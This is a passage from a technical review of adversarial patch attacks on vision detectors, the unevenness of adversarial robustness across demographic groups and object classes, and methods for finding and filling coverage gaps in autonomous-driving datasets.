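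Natural-looking patches are also weaker attacks. Without a defence, average precision was 71 to 73 against the two natural-looking kinds and 34 to 44 against the ordinary ones, so a defence had less to recover. But this explains only part of the difference, because NAPGuard also recovered a smaller share of the loss caused by the natural-looking patch DM-NAP (13%) than of the loss caused by T-SEA (about 76%), measured against the score of 92.7 without patches.

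Retraining provides stronger evidence than the distances. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on the APDE training images, which include both kinds of natural-looking patch. NAPGuard's score against DM-NAP rose from 71.4 to 85.7, and its scores against all five main attacks were then between 85.1 and 86.3, so it no longer did worse on natural-looking patches. This fits a coverage gap in NAPGuard's original training data, but the new data was also larger, and the training and test patches came from the same attack methods.

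### Attacks left out of training

Retraining on APDE improved average precision by 15.09 points, averaged over the three defences and seven attacks. The average gain was 9.6 points for the five attacks whose methods were in the training data and 28.7 points for the two left out, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt.

Despite the larger gain, the defences still scored lower on the two unfamiliar attacks than on the five familiar ones. Their average rose from 27.9 to 56.6 on the unfamiliar attacks and from 68.3 to 77.9 on the familiar ones. SAC's score against AdvCloak rose by 67 points, and without that result the average gain on unfamiliar attacks would drop from 28.7 points to 21.

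The supplement compares APDE with two older patch collections, Apricot (60 patches in 1,011 images) and GAP (25 patches in 9,266 images). None of the three training sets contained either of the two test attacks.

| Training data | SAC, cloak | SAC, T-shirt | Adyolo, cloak | Adyolo, T-shirt | NAPGuard, cloak | NAPGuard, T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 | 34.3 | 18.3 | 8.2 | 52.2 | 50.2 |
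| Apricot | not tested | not tested | 14.4 | 17.3 | 43.9 | 41.3 |
| GAP | 63.2 | 45.1 | 21.0 | 29.8 | as original | as original |
| APDE | 71.3 | 64.5 | 22.4 | 37.5 | 73.2 | 70.9 |

NAPGuard was originally trained on GAP, so the first row already gives its GAP result. APDE did better than the older collections in every comparison, including those with patches absent from every training set. This fits the coverage claim, because more examples of other attacks would not help if each attack were a separate problem.

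The experiment does not establish which property of APDE was responsible. APDE has more patches and images than GAP, but its training images also resemble the test images more closely, because the same team pasted all the patches onto people in the same way. Apricot has more patches than GAP and still gave worse results, so the number of patches alone cannot explain the results. A cleaner test would use the same photographs and the same number of images, and vary only the number of attack methods.

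The two unfamiliar attacks also included only three patches. AdvCloak's two were made to fool YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 respectively, and AdvTshirt's one was made to fool YOLOv2. The training data contained other patches made to fool both detectors. The results therefore show that learning carried over to new attack methods, but provide little evidence about patches developed on an unfamiliar detector. Even after retraining, Adyolo scored below 38 on both attacks, so more varied data did not make every defence effective.

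### Objections and replies

An attacker who knows the defence can design a pattern to get past it. In the adaptive attacks that Zheng and colleagues ran, SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD lost little of its effect. They attribute PAD's resistance partly to the difficulty of calculating how a change to the image affects PAD's output. That protection may fail once someone finds a better way to do the calculation. Zheng and colleagues report no adaptive attacks on the defences retrained with APDE, so the 15-point gain applies to attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

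PBCAT best answers this objection, because it has no separate patch finder to fool and was tested against attacks with full access to the detector. In the same tests, NAPGuard scored 47.0 against AdvPatch and no more than 2.2 against the clothing attacks. PBCAT's scores of 56 to 78 are a large improvement but still 18 to 36 points below its scores on unattacked images, so training on attacks makes new attacks less effective without preventing them.

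Protection can also fail when the attacker makes a different kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 networks listed for resisting small changes in every pixel and tested them under other limits as well. It reports that this exposed worst-case failures hidden by the usual test. Protection can also fail when the attacker's goal changes. Without a defence, a patch designed to look like a person to YOLOv2 gave false people an average precision of 35.4. Adyolo reduced this only to 35.1, while PAD and NutNet reduced it to zero.

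The supplement also warns that NAPGuard, trained only on rectangular patches, does worse on irregular shapes. In its figures, though, shape seems to matter less than pattern. NAPGuard scored 78.5 against a square patch and 74 to 77 against round, dog-shaped and cartoon patches, but only 52.2 against the rectangular AdvCloak. Training on several kinds of attack is a partial remedy, as PBCAT showed with patches and noise, but someone still has to choose the mixture, and that choice changed results by tens of points.

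Robust networks are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of the same design and found that, without an attack, the robust ones were an average of 7.9 points less accurate. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the difference was 8.5 points. The newest CIFAR-10 networks lose less accuracy. The 2023 network is 93.25% accurate, about 2 points below the 95.34% of an ordinary network with the same design. The loss can be larger than average for particular classes of object.

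Detectors may lose less accuracy on unattacked images. PBCAT lowered average precision on one set of unattacked photographs from 96.2 to 95.4 and raised it on a set of computer-generated scenes from 86.4 to 92.5. Retraining a patch finder leaves the detector unchanged. SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard in their original form had almost no effect on images without patches.

The computation required varies just as much. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. PBCAT uses one calculation to update both the attack and the weights, which brings the total close to that of ordinary training.

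Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary network gets 95.34% of unattacked images right and every attacked image wrong, while a robust one gets 93.25% of unattacked images and 70.69% of attacked images right. The robust network makes fewer errors overall only if attackers have altered more than about 3% of all images. There are no confirmed malicious attacks of this kind on vehicles in service, so ordinary training is clearly better by this count. But the count gives every error equal weight, and an attacker would choose targets where one error does the most harm, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian.

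## Experiments on who and what is easier to attack

Robust accuracy is an average, so a model that scores 70% may resist attacks equally well on every class of object, or resist nearly all attacks on some classes and almost none on others. If a gap in the training data makes a model bad at detecting a group of people, the same gap might also make its detection of that group the easiest to attack. Testing this requires measuring vulnerability separately for each group.

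### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of points where its answer changes. The distance from an image to the nearest boundary is therefore the size of the smallest change that alters the answer. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, build their measure on this distance. For a group P and an attacker who can make changes up to size τ, they calculate

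safe share(P, τ) = (images in P that the model gets right and that lie farther than τ from the boundary) / (all images in P)

The model either gets the remaining images wrong already or can be fooled on them by this attacker.

In an invented example, a model correctly classifies nine of the ten faces in each of two groups, so its accuracy is 90% for both. In group A, those nine faces lie 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 from the decision boundary. In group B, the distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1. If an attacker can shift each face by at most τ = 0.5, seven of the ten faces in A are safe, but only three in B.

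The gap depends on τ, and at τ = 1.4 it shrinks to one safe face in one group and none in the other. Nanda and colleagues therefore also plot each group's safe share against τ and compare the areas under the curves. The areas are 0.78 for A and 0.39 for B, so B scores (0.39 − 0.78)/0.78 = −0.5.

This area is the group's average distance to the boundary, with every error counted as zero. A group can therefore score badly because the model often misclassifies its members, because the members it classifies correctly lie close to the boundary, or both. To separate the two causes, Nanda and colleagues also define a version that counts only correct classifications. In the example, this version is 7/9 for A and 3/9 for B.

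Nobody can calculate exact distances for a large neural network. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and randomized smoothing gives a lower bound for a version of the network that averages its answers over noisy copies of the image. Nanda and colleagues checked both approaches against exact distances on a simple linear model. For 151 classes and groups, two attack methods correctly identified whether the group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases, and smoothing did so in 101, compared with about half for guessing.

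### Faces by race, sex and age

Nanda and colleagues applied the measure to two general image collections and two sets of faces, UTKFace and Adience. UTKFace has about 23,700 photographs labelled by race, sex and age, and Adience has about 17,500 labelled by sex and age. The networks sorted the faces into age groups, so a successful attack changed only the estimated age. The researchers themselves call this task flawed. The experiment can show whether robustness is uneven, but not how much harm that unevenness would cause.

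On UTKFace, all the networks tested with smoothing tended to be less robust for Black faces and people aged 40 to 60, and more robust for Asian faces and children up to 15. The ranking of other age groups varied by network. On Adience, the linear model's robustness differed only slightly by sex.

Scarcity does not explain the contrast between Black and Asian faces, because UTKFace has roughly 4,500 Black faces and only 3,400 Asian ones. Age might explain it, since a small child is presumably easy to place in the youngest group, and a racial group with many children in its photographs would therefore look more robust. Nanda and colleagues broke the results down by race and by age separately, so they did not rule this out.

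They also found differences between groups in networks pretrained on ImageNet after a single pass through UTKFace, and concluded that pretraining can introduce them. A network trained from scratch showed almost no differences at that stage, but its predictions were still mostly guesses, so the comparison is weak evidence about where the differences came from.

### Cats and cars

Adversarial training protects some classes much better than others, even when the dataset has the same number of images in each class. Xu, Liu and colleagues showed this in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) using CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Their attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

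| Class | Error without attack, ordinary training | Error without attack, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image, so all its classes were equally vulnerable. Adversarial training cut the average error under attack to 56.4%. It lowered the error for all four classes in the table, but by far more for cars than for cats.

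The change on unattacked images is more troubling, because adversarial training lowered accuracy by 23.5 percentage points for cats and only 4.3 for cars. The error rate roughly tripled for both (3.1 times for cats and 3.4 for cars), so whether the training treated cats worse on ordinary images depends on the measure. But road users whose detection accuracy fell as much as the cats' did would care about the 23.5 extra errors per hundred images.

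*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found differences between classes across datasets, network designs and training settings, and adversarial training seemed to make them worse. It attributed these differences partly to networks confusing some classes because their features are similar.

### Why the harder class loses out

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two classes of equal size, one of which varies more than the other. In an invented example, the only measured feature averages −2 in the narrow class, with a standard deviation of 1, and +2 in the wide class, with a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can shift the feature by 1.

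Without an attack, the boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.34. An attack effectively moves the class averages to −1 and +1, so the classes overlap more and the best boundary shifts to +0.24, closer to the wide class. This shift prevents many errors on the narrow class, whose images cluster near their average, and adds fewer errors on the wide class, whose images are more spread out.

| Boundary | Narrow class, no attack | Wide class, no attack | Narrow class, attacked | Wide class, attacked |
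|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without attack | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Best under attack | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

The average error under attack falls from 25.3% to 23.0%, but the wide class becomes easier to attack. Both boundaries are based on perfect knowledge of the two classes, so more examples would not remove the disparity.

Xu and colleagues prove that the part about unattacked inputs holds for any number of pixels. Robust training raises the wide class's error and lowers the narrow class's error, compared with ordinary training. Real networks fit this only partly. Robust training raised the error on unattacked cars from 1.8% to 6.1%, although cars are the easy class and the theory predicts that their error should fall.

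### Reweighting and wider attack limits

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy, Fair Robust Learning, that adds no data. It starts from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly checks each class on held-out images. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance (five points in the table), the algorithm gives that class more weight in the loss or lets the training attacks on it make larger changes, up to 16 levels instead of 8.

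| Dataset and training | Average error, no attack | Worst class, no attack | Average error, attacked | Worst class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10, more weight | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10, larger attacks | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 9.4% | 19.8% | 46.4% | 73.7% |
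| SVHN, both | 7.7% | 12.8% | 43.9% | 64.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the combined method cut the worst class's error under attack by 13 points but lowered average accuracy on unattacked images by 1.5 points. The worst class's error under attack was still about 17 points above the average. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the averages improved too. The paper's tables differ by a point on the error rate for unattacked cat images.

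Later methods refine the same two adjustments. One, DAFA, encourages a trade of robustness between similar classes, according to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025). *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) objects that most methods choose the class weights by rule of thumb.

### Robustness when some classes are rare

Road data is never as balanced as CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) removed training images from CIFAR-10 so that the most common class had 10 to 100 times as many as the rarest. The test set kept equal numbers of each class. The table gives accuracy for adversarial training and for their method, RoBal.

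| Most common to rarest | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked | RoBal, no attack | RoBal, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 79.5% | 35.5% | 81.2% | 38.9% |
| 20 to 1 | 74.1% | 32.0% | 78.5% | 37.6% |
| 50 to 1 | 62.3% | 28.2% | 73.9% | 32.7% |
| 100 to 1 | 56.7% | 26.0% | 68.1% | 29.0% |

A more unequal set also has fewer images in total, so either change could explain the decline. To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained on a balanced set of the same reduced size. Every class did worse than it had with the full dataset. On the unequal set, accuracy fell steadily from the common classes to the rare ones, and the common classes resisted attacks better than they did with balanced data. Having fewer images therefore hurts every class, and imbalance also shifts robustness from rare classes to common ones.

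Part of this shift comes from the network's tendency to predict common classes. Wu and colleagues corrected for this after training by lowering each class's score according to the logarithm of its number of training images. With a class imbalance of 50 to 1, the correction raised accuracy on unattacked images from 62.3% to 74.3%, so the network had learned more about the rare classes than its uncorrected predictions showed. Accuracy under attack rose only from 28.2% to 30.5%. Showing the same rare images more often during training lowered both figures.

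Weak attacks can make a remedy look more effective than it is. One adjustment raised accuracy from 29.3% to 39.1% under a standard attack but left it at 28.2% under the stronger AutoAttack. A comparison of groups that uses the weaker attack could therefore overstate how well a group is protected.

Training on more varied examples seems to make models more robust to attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) found that training on altered copies of the images significantly improved robustness, and its experiments suggest that the copies help by making the data more diverse. *TAET* (2025) still describes robustness with rare classes as relatively little studied.

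### Difficulty and count

Rarity cannot be the only cause of unequal robustness, because cats were the weakest class even though they had 5,000 images, as many as cars. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) estimated the robustness of each class in 17 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, and cats were the least robust class in 76% of them. More robust networks also tended to have larger differences between classes. Shah and colleagues suggest that vulnerability is a property of the data rather than of the training method.

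However, equal numbers of images per class do not guarantee equal coverage. If cats vary more in pose and shape than cars, 5,000 images cover less of that variety, and cats are "difficult" partly because the class has too few images. The experiments on balanced data do not rule this out. The two-class example shows that some disparity can remain with unlimited data, but not how much of the gap between cats and cars would remain.

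Rarity can also make a difficult class more vulnerable. If the wide class in that example makes up one image in ten instead of half, the boundary with the lowest average error under attack moves farther into that class, and the class's error under attack rises from 35% to 58%. This happens even with perfect knowledge of both classes, because errors on the rare class count for less in the average.

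How well a network recognises a class depends on how common that class is relative to the classes it resembles. Wu and colleagues' network, trained on the 50 to 1 dataset, recognised cats better than one trained on balanced data, although it had fewer than 1,400 cat images if the dataset was built in the usual way. Cats were still more common than six other classes, including dogs and deer, so the network was biased towards predicting "cat". Recognition of wheelchair users might therefore depend on how common they are relative to cyclists or pushchairs, rather than on their share of the whole dataset.

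### Pedestrians and faces in recent tests

Few experiments attack pedestrian detectors and compare the results by age, sex or skin tone. Such comparisons matter most for children, because Li and colleagues found that detectors miss them far more often than adults even without an attack. If a detector's confidence is 0.9 for an adult and 0.6 for a child, a patch that lowers both by 0.2 hides only the child at a detection threshold of 0.5.

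A detector that works equally well across conditions without an attack can still be easier to fool in some of them. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a detector found people without a patch 100% of the time in all six kinds of movement tested. When people wore the attack patch, it found them 8.7% of the time when they stood, 15.8% when they ran and 35.6% when they walked. Clothing folds and swings as people move, which probably disrupts the pattern, so this difference may have little to do with training data.

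Results for faces are mixed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) was less successful at making models confuse Black celebrities with others, the reverse of the UTKFace pattern. But it included only three Black celebrities and warns against drawing conclusions.

*Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a group missing from the training data is also easier to attack. It studies software that detects fake faces, such as printed photographs held up to a camera. The models were trained on African and East Asian faces but not Central Asian ones. The best model wrongly rejected 2.89% of genuine Central Asian faces, compared with 0.73% of African and 0.47% of East Asian ones. However, it accepted none of the Central Asian fakes, compared with 0.60% of the fakes in each of the other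 groups.

The model therefore worked less well for the group missing from its training data, but that group was not easier to attack, as one would expect if the model treats unfamiliar faces as suspicious. This evidence is preliminary because the paper's figures for Central Asian faces are identical to those for silicone masks, which the researchers also left out of training, so the two test sets may not be separate.

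The African and East Asian groups had 500 people each, so the number of people cannot explain why a smaller model trained from scratch accepted 1.26% of African fakes and no East Asian ones. The pretrained model accepted 0.60% of both. The smaller model's difference might be due to chance, because just restarting its training could lower its overall accuracy from 96% to 92%.

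## Trials of finding and filling coverage gaps

Ntung and colleagues knew which faces their training data lacked because they had left those faces out themselves. Developers of driving systems usually have to find the gaps, so they start a repair by listing what the data must contain.

### From a guideword to a data requirement

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP (hazard and operability study) to find out how a plant could go wrong. Experts combine each part of a design with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "other than", and ask what would follow if the part deviated in that way. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the use of HAZOP on datasets. One example they give of a deviation is missing data on pedestrians at night. The invented analysis below covers that example.

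| Guideword | Deviation in the data | Possible effect on the road |
|---|---|---|
| No | No pedestrians on unlit roads | The detector misses people lit only by headlights |
| Less | Few night-time pedestrians beyond 50 metres | The detector finds people too late for the car to stop |
| Part of | Only adults, or only people under street lamps | The car reacts later to children or to people in the dark |
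| Other than | Dark figures that annotators overlooked | Training penalises the detector for finding such people |
| As well as | Long videos of a few people, counted frame by frame | Developers overestimate how many people the data covers |

Some versions of HAZOP add guidewords for machine learning. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) includes "incomplete", "perturbed" for data that attackers have altered, and "incapable" for data that nobody can label. One of its remedies is to keep accuracy on critical objects above "X", a threshold that engineers must choose.

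To turn the "less" row into a number, suppose the operational design domain (ODD) includes unlit rural roads at up to 80 km/h. Braking from that speed at 7 metres per second squared takes about 35 metres, and taking one second to detect a pedestrian and apply the brakes adds another 22. The detector therefore has to find the pedestrian from about 60 metres away.

Next, engineers need to set a tolerable failure rate, such as fewer than 1% of encounters ending with a detection later than that. If the true rate were 1%, a test on 299 independent encounters would still produce no failures about 5% of the time (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). A measurable requirement could then read: "The test set shall contain at least 299 different pedestrians on unlit roads, each recorded continuously from 80 to 60 metres away." If the detector failed once, the same 95% confidence would require 473 encounters. A separate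 guarantee for children would require another 299 encounters.

No comparable formula gives the size of the training set. Engineers have to train on increasing amounts of data until the error on those test encounters stops falling.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, derived requirements for a daytime case. A car travelling at 60 km/h must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from the crossing, detect each one in at least four out of five frames, and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. The researchers assume that comfortable braking slows the car by 20 km/h each second, so stopping takes three seconds and 25 metres. The remaining 25 metres leave 1.5 seconds for detection and for the brakes to respond.

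They derived 14 data requirements from these limits and checked them against JAAD, a public set of street videos. The videos contained no fog, no running pedestrians and no people with disabilities, and most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The analysis exposed these gaps even though the five completeness requirements specify only a "sufficient range" of conditions or examples, not how many would be enough.

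The detector trained on JAAD had a log-average miss rate (the share of people missed, averaged over several false-alarm levels) of 29% for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. If the car's camera, which produces images 1,280 pixels wide, had a 50-degree field of view, an adult 1.75 metres tall would appear 48 pixels tall at 50 metres. These results would then exclude most people at the distance the safety requirement depends on.

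### A stop-sign dataset with too little rain

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a later worked example that goes from the safety requirement to a repair. It starts with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. This becomes a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and then a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across six varying features.

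Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations. One data requirement is that the dataset must include samples of every viable combination. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. If every combination were viable and had to appear with every kind of sign, it would need at least 74,304 images, one for each case.

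The check found too few images of heavy rain, and the developers in the example filled the gap with synthetic ones. They used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, then inspected a random sample of the generated images. Hawkins gives no scores from before and after the synthetic images were added, so the example doesn't show whether they helped.

Two other repairs in the example satisfied a requirement without adding coverage. The car was to drive in the United Kingdom but the images came from Germany, so the developers removed signs that British roads do not have. The dataset still lacked any British signs that are not used in Germany. Warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife were too rare, so the developers merged them into one class. This made the classes more balanced but added no pictures of deer signs.

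### Covering pairs of conditions

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible, but testing each condition separately misses dangerous combinations. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a 2024 poster by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues from NIST and Virginia Tech, notes that accidents can involve several conditions at once, as when a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Tests of conventional critical software measure which parts of the code have run, but this gives little information about a neural network, which runs the same calculations on every image.

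Combinatorial coverage measures the inputs instead. It is the share of all possible combinations of t factor values that appear in the data at least once. The earlier example of a road-user detector had five factors, with 4, 5, 6, 5 and 4 values. Multiplying the numbers of values for each of the ten pairs of factors and adding the products gives

20 + 24 + 20 + 16 + 30 + 25 + 20 + 30 + 24 + 20 = 229 pairs of values.

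One scene contains ten of these pairs, such as "fog and wheelchair user" and "fog and unlit night", so a few well-chosen scenes cover many of them.

| What the data must cover | Combinations | Fewest scenes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each value once | 24 | 6 |
| Each pair of values | 229 | 30 |
| Each set of three values | 1,086 | At least 150 |
| All five factors together | 2,400 | 2,400 |

Covering every pair of factor values takes at least 30 scenes, because each of the six road types must appear in each of the five weathers. A careful arrangement of the other factors achieves that minimum. One image of a pair is hardly enough to learn from, but even 200 images of each scene would total only 6,000.

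*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applied this approach to an internal driving-perception project and two public datasets. It produced datasets of practical size that covered every pair, and extended an initial dataset step by step. Someone still has to check the combinations a program selects. Sahu and Carlan, who use a related measure called k-projection coverage, give the example of a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow.

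The same counting can compare two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, measure the difference between datasets by the combinations that one contains and the other lacks. Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak illustrate this in slides for the American nuclear regulator, using a model that looks for aeroplanes in aerial pictures of California. A model trained on the southern pictures did worse on the northern ones, but a model trained on the northern pictures performed as well on the southern ones, although the northern set was only half as large. About 12% of the pairs of image features in the northern set were missing from the southern set, while only 2% of those in the southern set were missing from the northern set. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* proposes using such differences to choose additional training samples.

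This single comparison of two regions supports the measure but does not prove that missing pairs caused the drop. Pair coverage also misses most sets of three values, since 30 scenes contain at most 300 of the 1,086. The case for stopping at pairs or triples comes largely from conventional software, where most known failures depend on only a few factors. Nobody has established that neural networks fail in the same way. The count also ignores any factor missing from the list, such as clothing or background colour.

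A dataset can also reach full coverage with easy images. Sahu and Carlan therefore add new test images when coverage falls short and check whether the model's score drops. It dropped in both of their case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks. The drop shows that the new images are difficult for the model, but only retraining can show whether more images like them would help.

### Searching for groups of errors

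An automatic search can find problems that nobody thought to list. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method. The method first runs the finished model on labelled images that the model has not trained on. A second network, trained on pictures and their captions, turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists. A clustering algorithm then looks for groups of similar images on which the model makes the same kind of mistake. Finally, the method describes each group with the closest match from a large set of phrases, which might be "person pushing a bicycle at night".

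The trial of Domino, a method for finding groups of errors, covered 1,235 tasks, each with one known group to find. Domino identified 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the group exactly in 35% of cases. Because it missed nearly two-thirds of the known groups, finding no group is poor evidence that a model has no systematic weakness.

A search can also find groups whose high error rates are due to chance. Suppose a detector misses every kind of pedestrian 10% of the time, and a program examines 1,000 separate groups of 20 pedestrians. About 11 of the groups will contain six or more misses, at least three times the average rate. Developers need new images that match a group's description to find out whether the weakness is real.

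People can also misinterpret the results. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people 40 groups that two such algorithms had found among an object detector's errors. The groups helped somewhat more than a naive baseline, but the participants struggled to work out what the images in a group had in common.

The most serious limitation for coverage is that these methods need labelled examples of the failure. They can find a condition that is rare in the evaluation data, but they cannot group errors on wheelchair users if the data contains no wheelchair users. *HiBug2* (2025) tries to predict weak groups beyond the evaluation set by combining visual attributes. Researchers then have to collect images of those groups to confirm the predictions.

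### Collecting missing cases from a fleet

Rare conditions are easier to collect with many cars. If a condition occurs once per million kilometres, 50 test cars driving 200 kilometres a day will encounter it about once every 100 days. A fleet of 100,000 customers' cars driving 40 kilometres a day will encounter it about four times a day. The cars cannot send everything they record, so onboard software uploads a short clip when it detects a trigger, such as hard braking or a mismatch between camera and radar readings. Annotators label the clip, and engineers retrain the model and send the new version to the fleet.

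Abbaspour and colleagues call this loop a data flywheel. They also describe data collection as an optimisation problem, in which the developer tries to fill the most gaps with the fewest kilometres driven. The school-bus session in Austin was a small, staged alternative in which Waymo brought the cars to the missing condition.

Companies publish few controlled trials of fleet collection. The closest is a 2020 experiment by Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues at Nvidia, reported in connection with *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*. They wanted to improve detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night. People selected one set of additional training frames, and an algorithm selected another by picking frames on which several versions of the detector disagreed. The algorithm's frames improved average precision about three times as much as the manually selected frames for pedestrians,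 and 4.4 times as much for bicycles.

Both sets targeted the same gap, so the experiment isolates the effect of the selection method better than a comparison with no new data would. But a ratio alone doesn't show how large the benefit is, since a tripled gain could mean three points instead of one. The frames also came from an existing pool of recordings, whereas a trigger in a customer's car has to select data in real time.

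A trigger based on disagreement or low confidence rarely saves cases where every version of the detector confidently misses the same person. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters with wheelchair users in fog. The detector has low confidence in 600 of them, and the trigger saves half of those. The detector confidently reports an empty road in the other 400, and the trigger saves 1%. The upload then contains 300 low-confidence clips and four confident misses, so confident misses make up 40% of the encounters but only 1.3% of the new data.

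Triggers that do not depend on the camera model reduce this problem. A lidar return where the camera reports nothing can reveal a missed person, and so can a human driver's sudden braking. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a Waymo program that flags poor driving in more than 100 million miles of autonomous travel. The program would catch a missed pedestrian if the car then drove badly, but perhaps not if the pedestrian stayed on the pavement. Developers can estimate what the triggers miss by having annotators check a small random sample of clips by hand.

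### Simulated and generated scenes

A child stepping in front of a car in fog is too dangerous to stage for a recording, but a simulator can render the scene from a model of the street. It can also calculate exact labels, even for people an annotator could barely see. A generative model can change the weather in a real picture or produce a new video from a layout of roads and objects. The video's labels come from that layout, so they are wrong if the model draws a pedestrian in a different place or leaves one out.

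Training on generated driving videos can raise a detector's score on real ones. In *Panacea* (2023), adding generated videos to the nuScenes training data raised a detector's mean average precision from 34.5 to 37.1. The videos added data generally and did not target a particular gap.

Longer training may explain many of the gains from generated data. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier trials usually trained a detector on generated data and then on real data, with twice as many passes through the data as the comparison model. When the comparison model's passes were doubled to match, the benefit of the generated data became negligible. The paper proposes instead editing new objects into real scenes, and reports gains from a small number of edited examples even with equal training.

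*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) comes closer to filling gaps. It uses Nvidia's world model, a network that generates plausible driving videos, to produce variations of recorded scenes, including versions with difficult weather. Adding these to the training data improved lane and object detection and reduced the problems caused by rare conditions. Nvidia sells the technology and ran the tests, so independent trials with equal training time would be valuable.

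Results were mixed for the specific gaps covered earlier. Artificial flare from emergency lights made one detector more confident and another less so, and generated weather did not improve the detection of pedestrians in fog. One likely reason is that simulated and real images differ in ways people hardly notice. If every wheelchair user in the training set is computer-generated, a detector can learn to recognize them by slightly too smooth edges or missing camera noise. It then does well on other generated images but misses real wheelchair users.

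In the stop-sign example, Hawkins describes using synthetic images in both the training and verification sets to stand in for cases that are hard to photograph. The selected model kept its required precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. If the artificial haze lacks an effect that real fog has on a camera, such as droplets on the windscreen, this result could overstate how well the model works on the road. Only real test images can expose this failure, and even a few dozen foggy ones could reveal a large difference.

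### Giving rare groups more weight

When new recordings are unavailable, developers can make the existing ones count differently. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all images. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues adapted for neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), lowers the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

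min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss in group g ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The algorithm gives each group a share that sets how much the group counts in training. After each step, it multiplies each share by exp(η × the group's loss) and rescales the shares to add up to one. If η is 0.5 and two groups with equal shares have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, the second group's share rises from 50% to 62%. Real training uses a much smaller η.

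The main test used pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land, so a network could do well by relying on the background. The next table compares ordinary training with group DRO. "Strong penalty" means training heavily penalised large weights, which makes it harder for a network to memorise individual images.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
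|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |

With the usual light penalty, both networks classified every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones. This left little loss in any group for the algorithm to reduce, and the networks had partly memorised the rare images instead of learning what distinguishes the birds. On a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group stayed at 41.1% when group DRO was used without the strong penalty, but reached 86.7% with it.

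Reweighting worked on the birds partly because the training set also had more than 1,000 waterbirds on water. The network had plenty of examples of the birds and only needed to stop relying on the background. Detecting pedestrians on snowy roads might be a similar problem if the data has many pedestrians and many snowy roads but few images of both together. The problem is different for wheelchair users if the data contains hardly any of them in any setting. Extra weight did little to close the skin-tone gap in Wilson and colleagues' small test.

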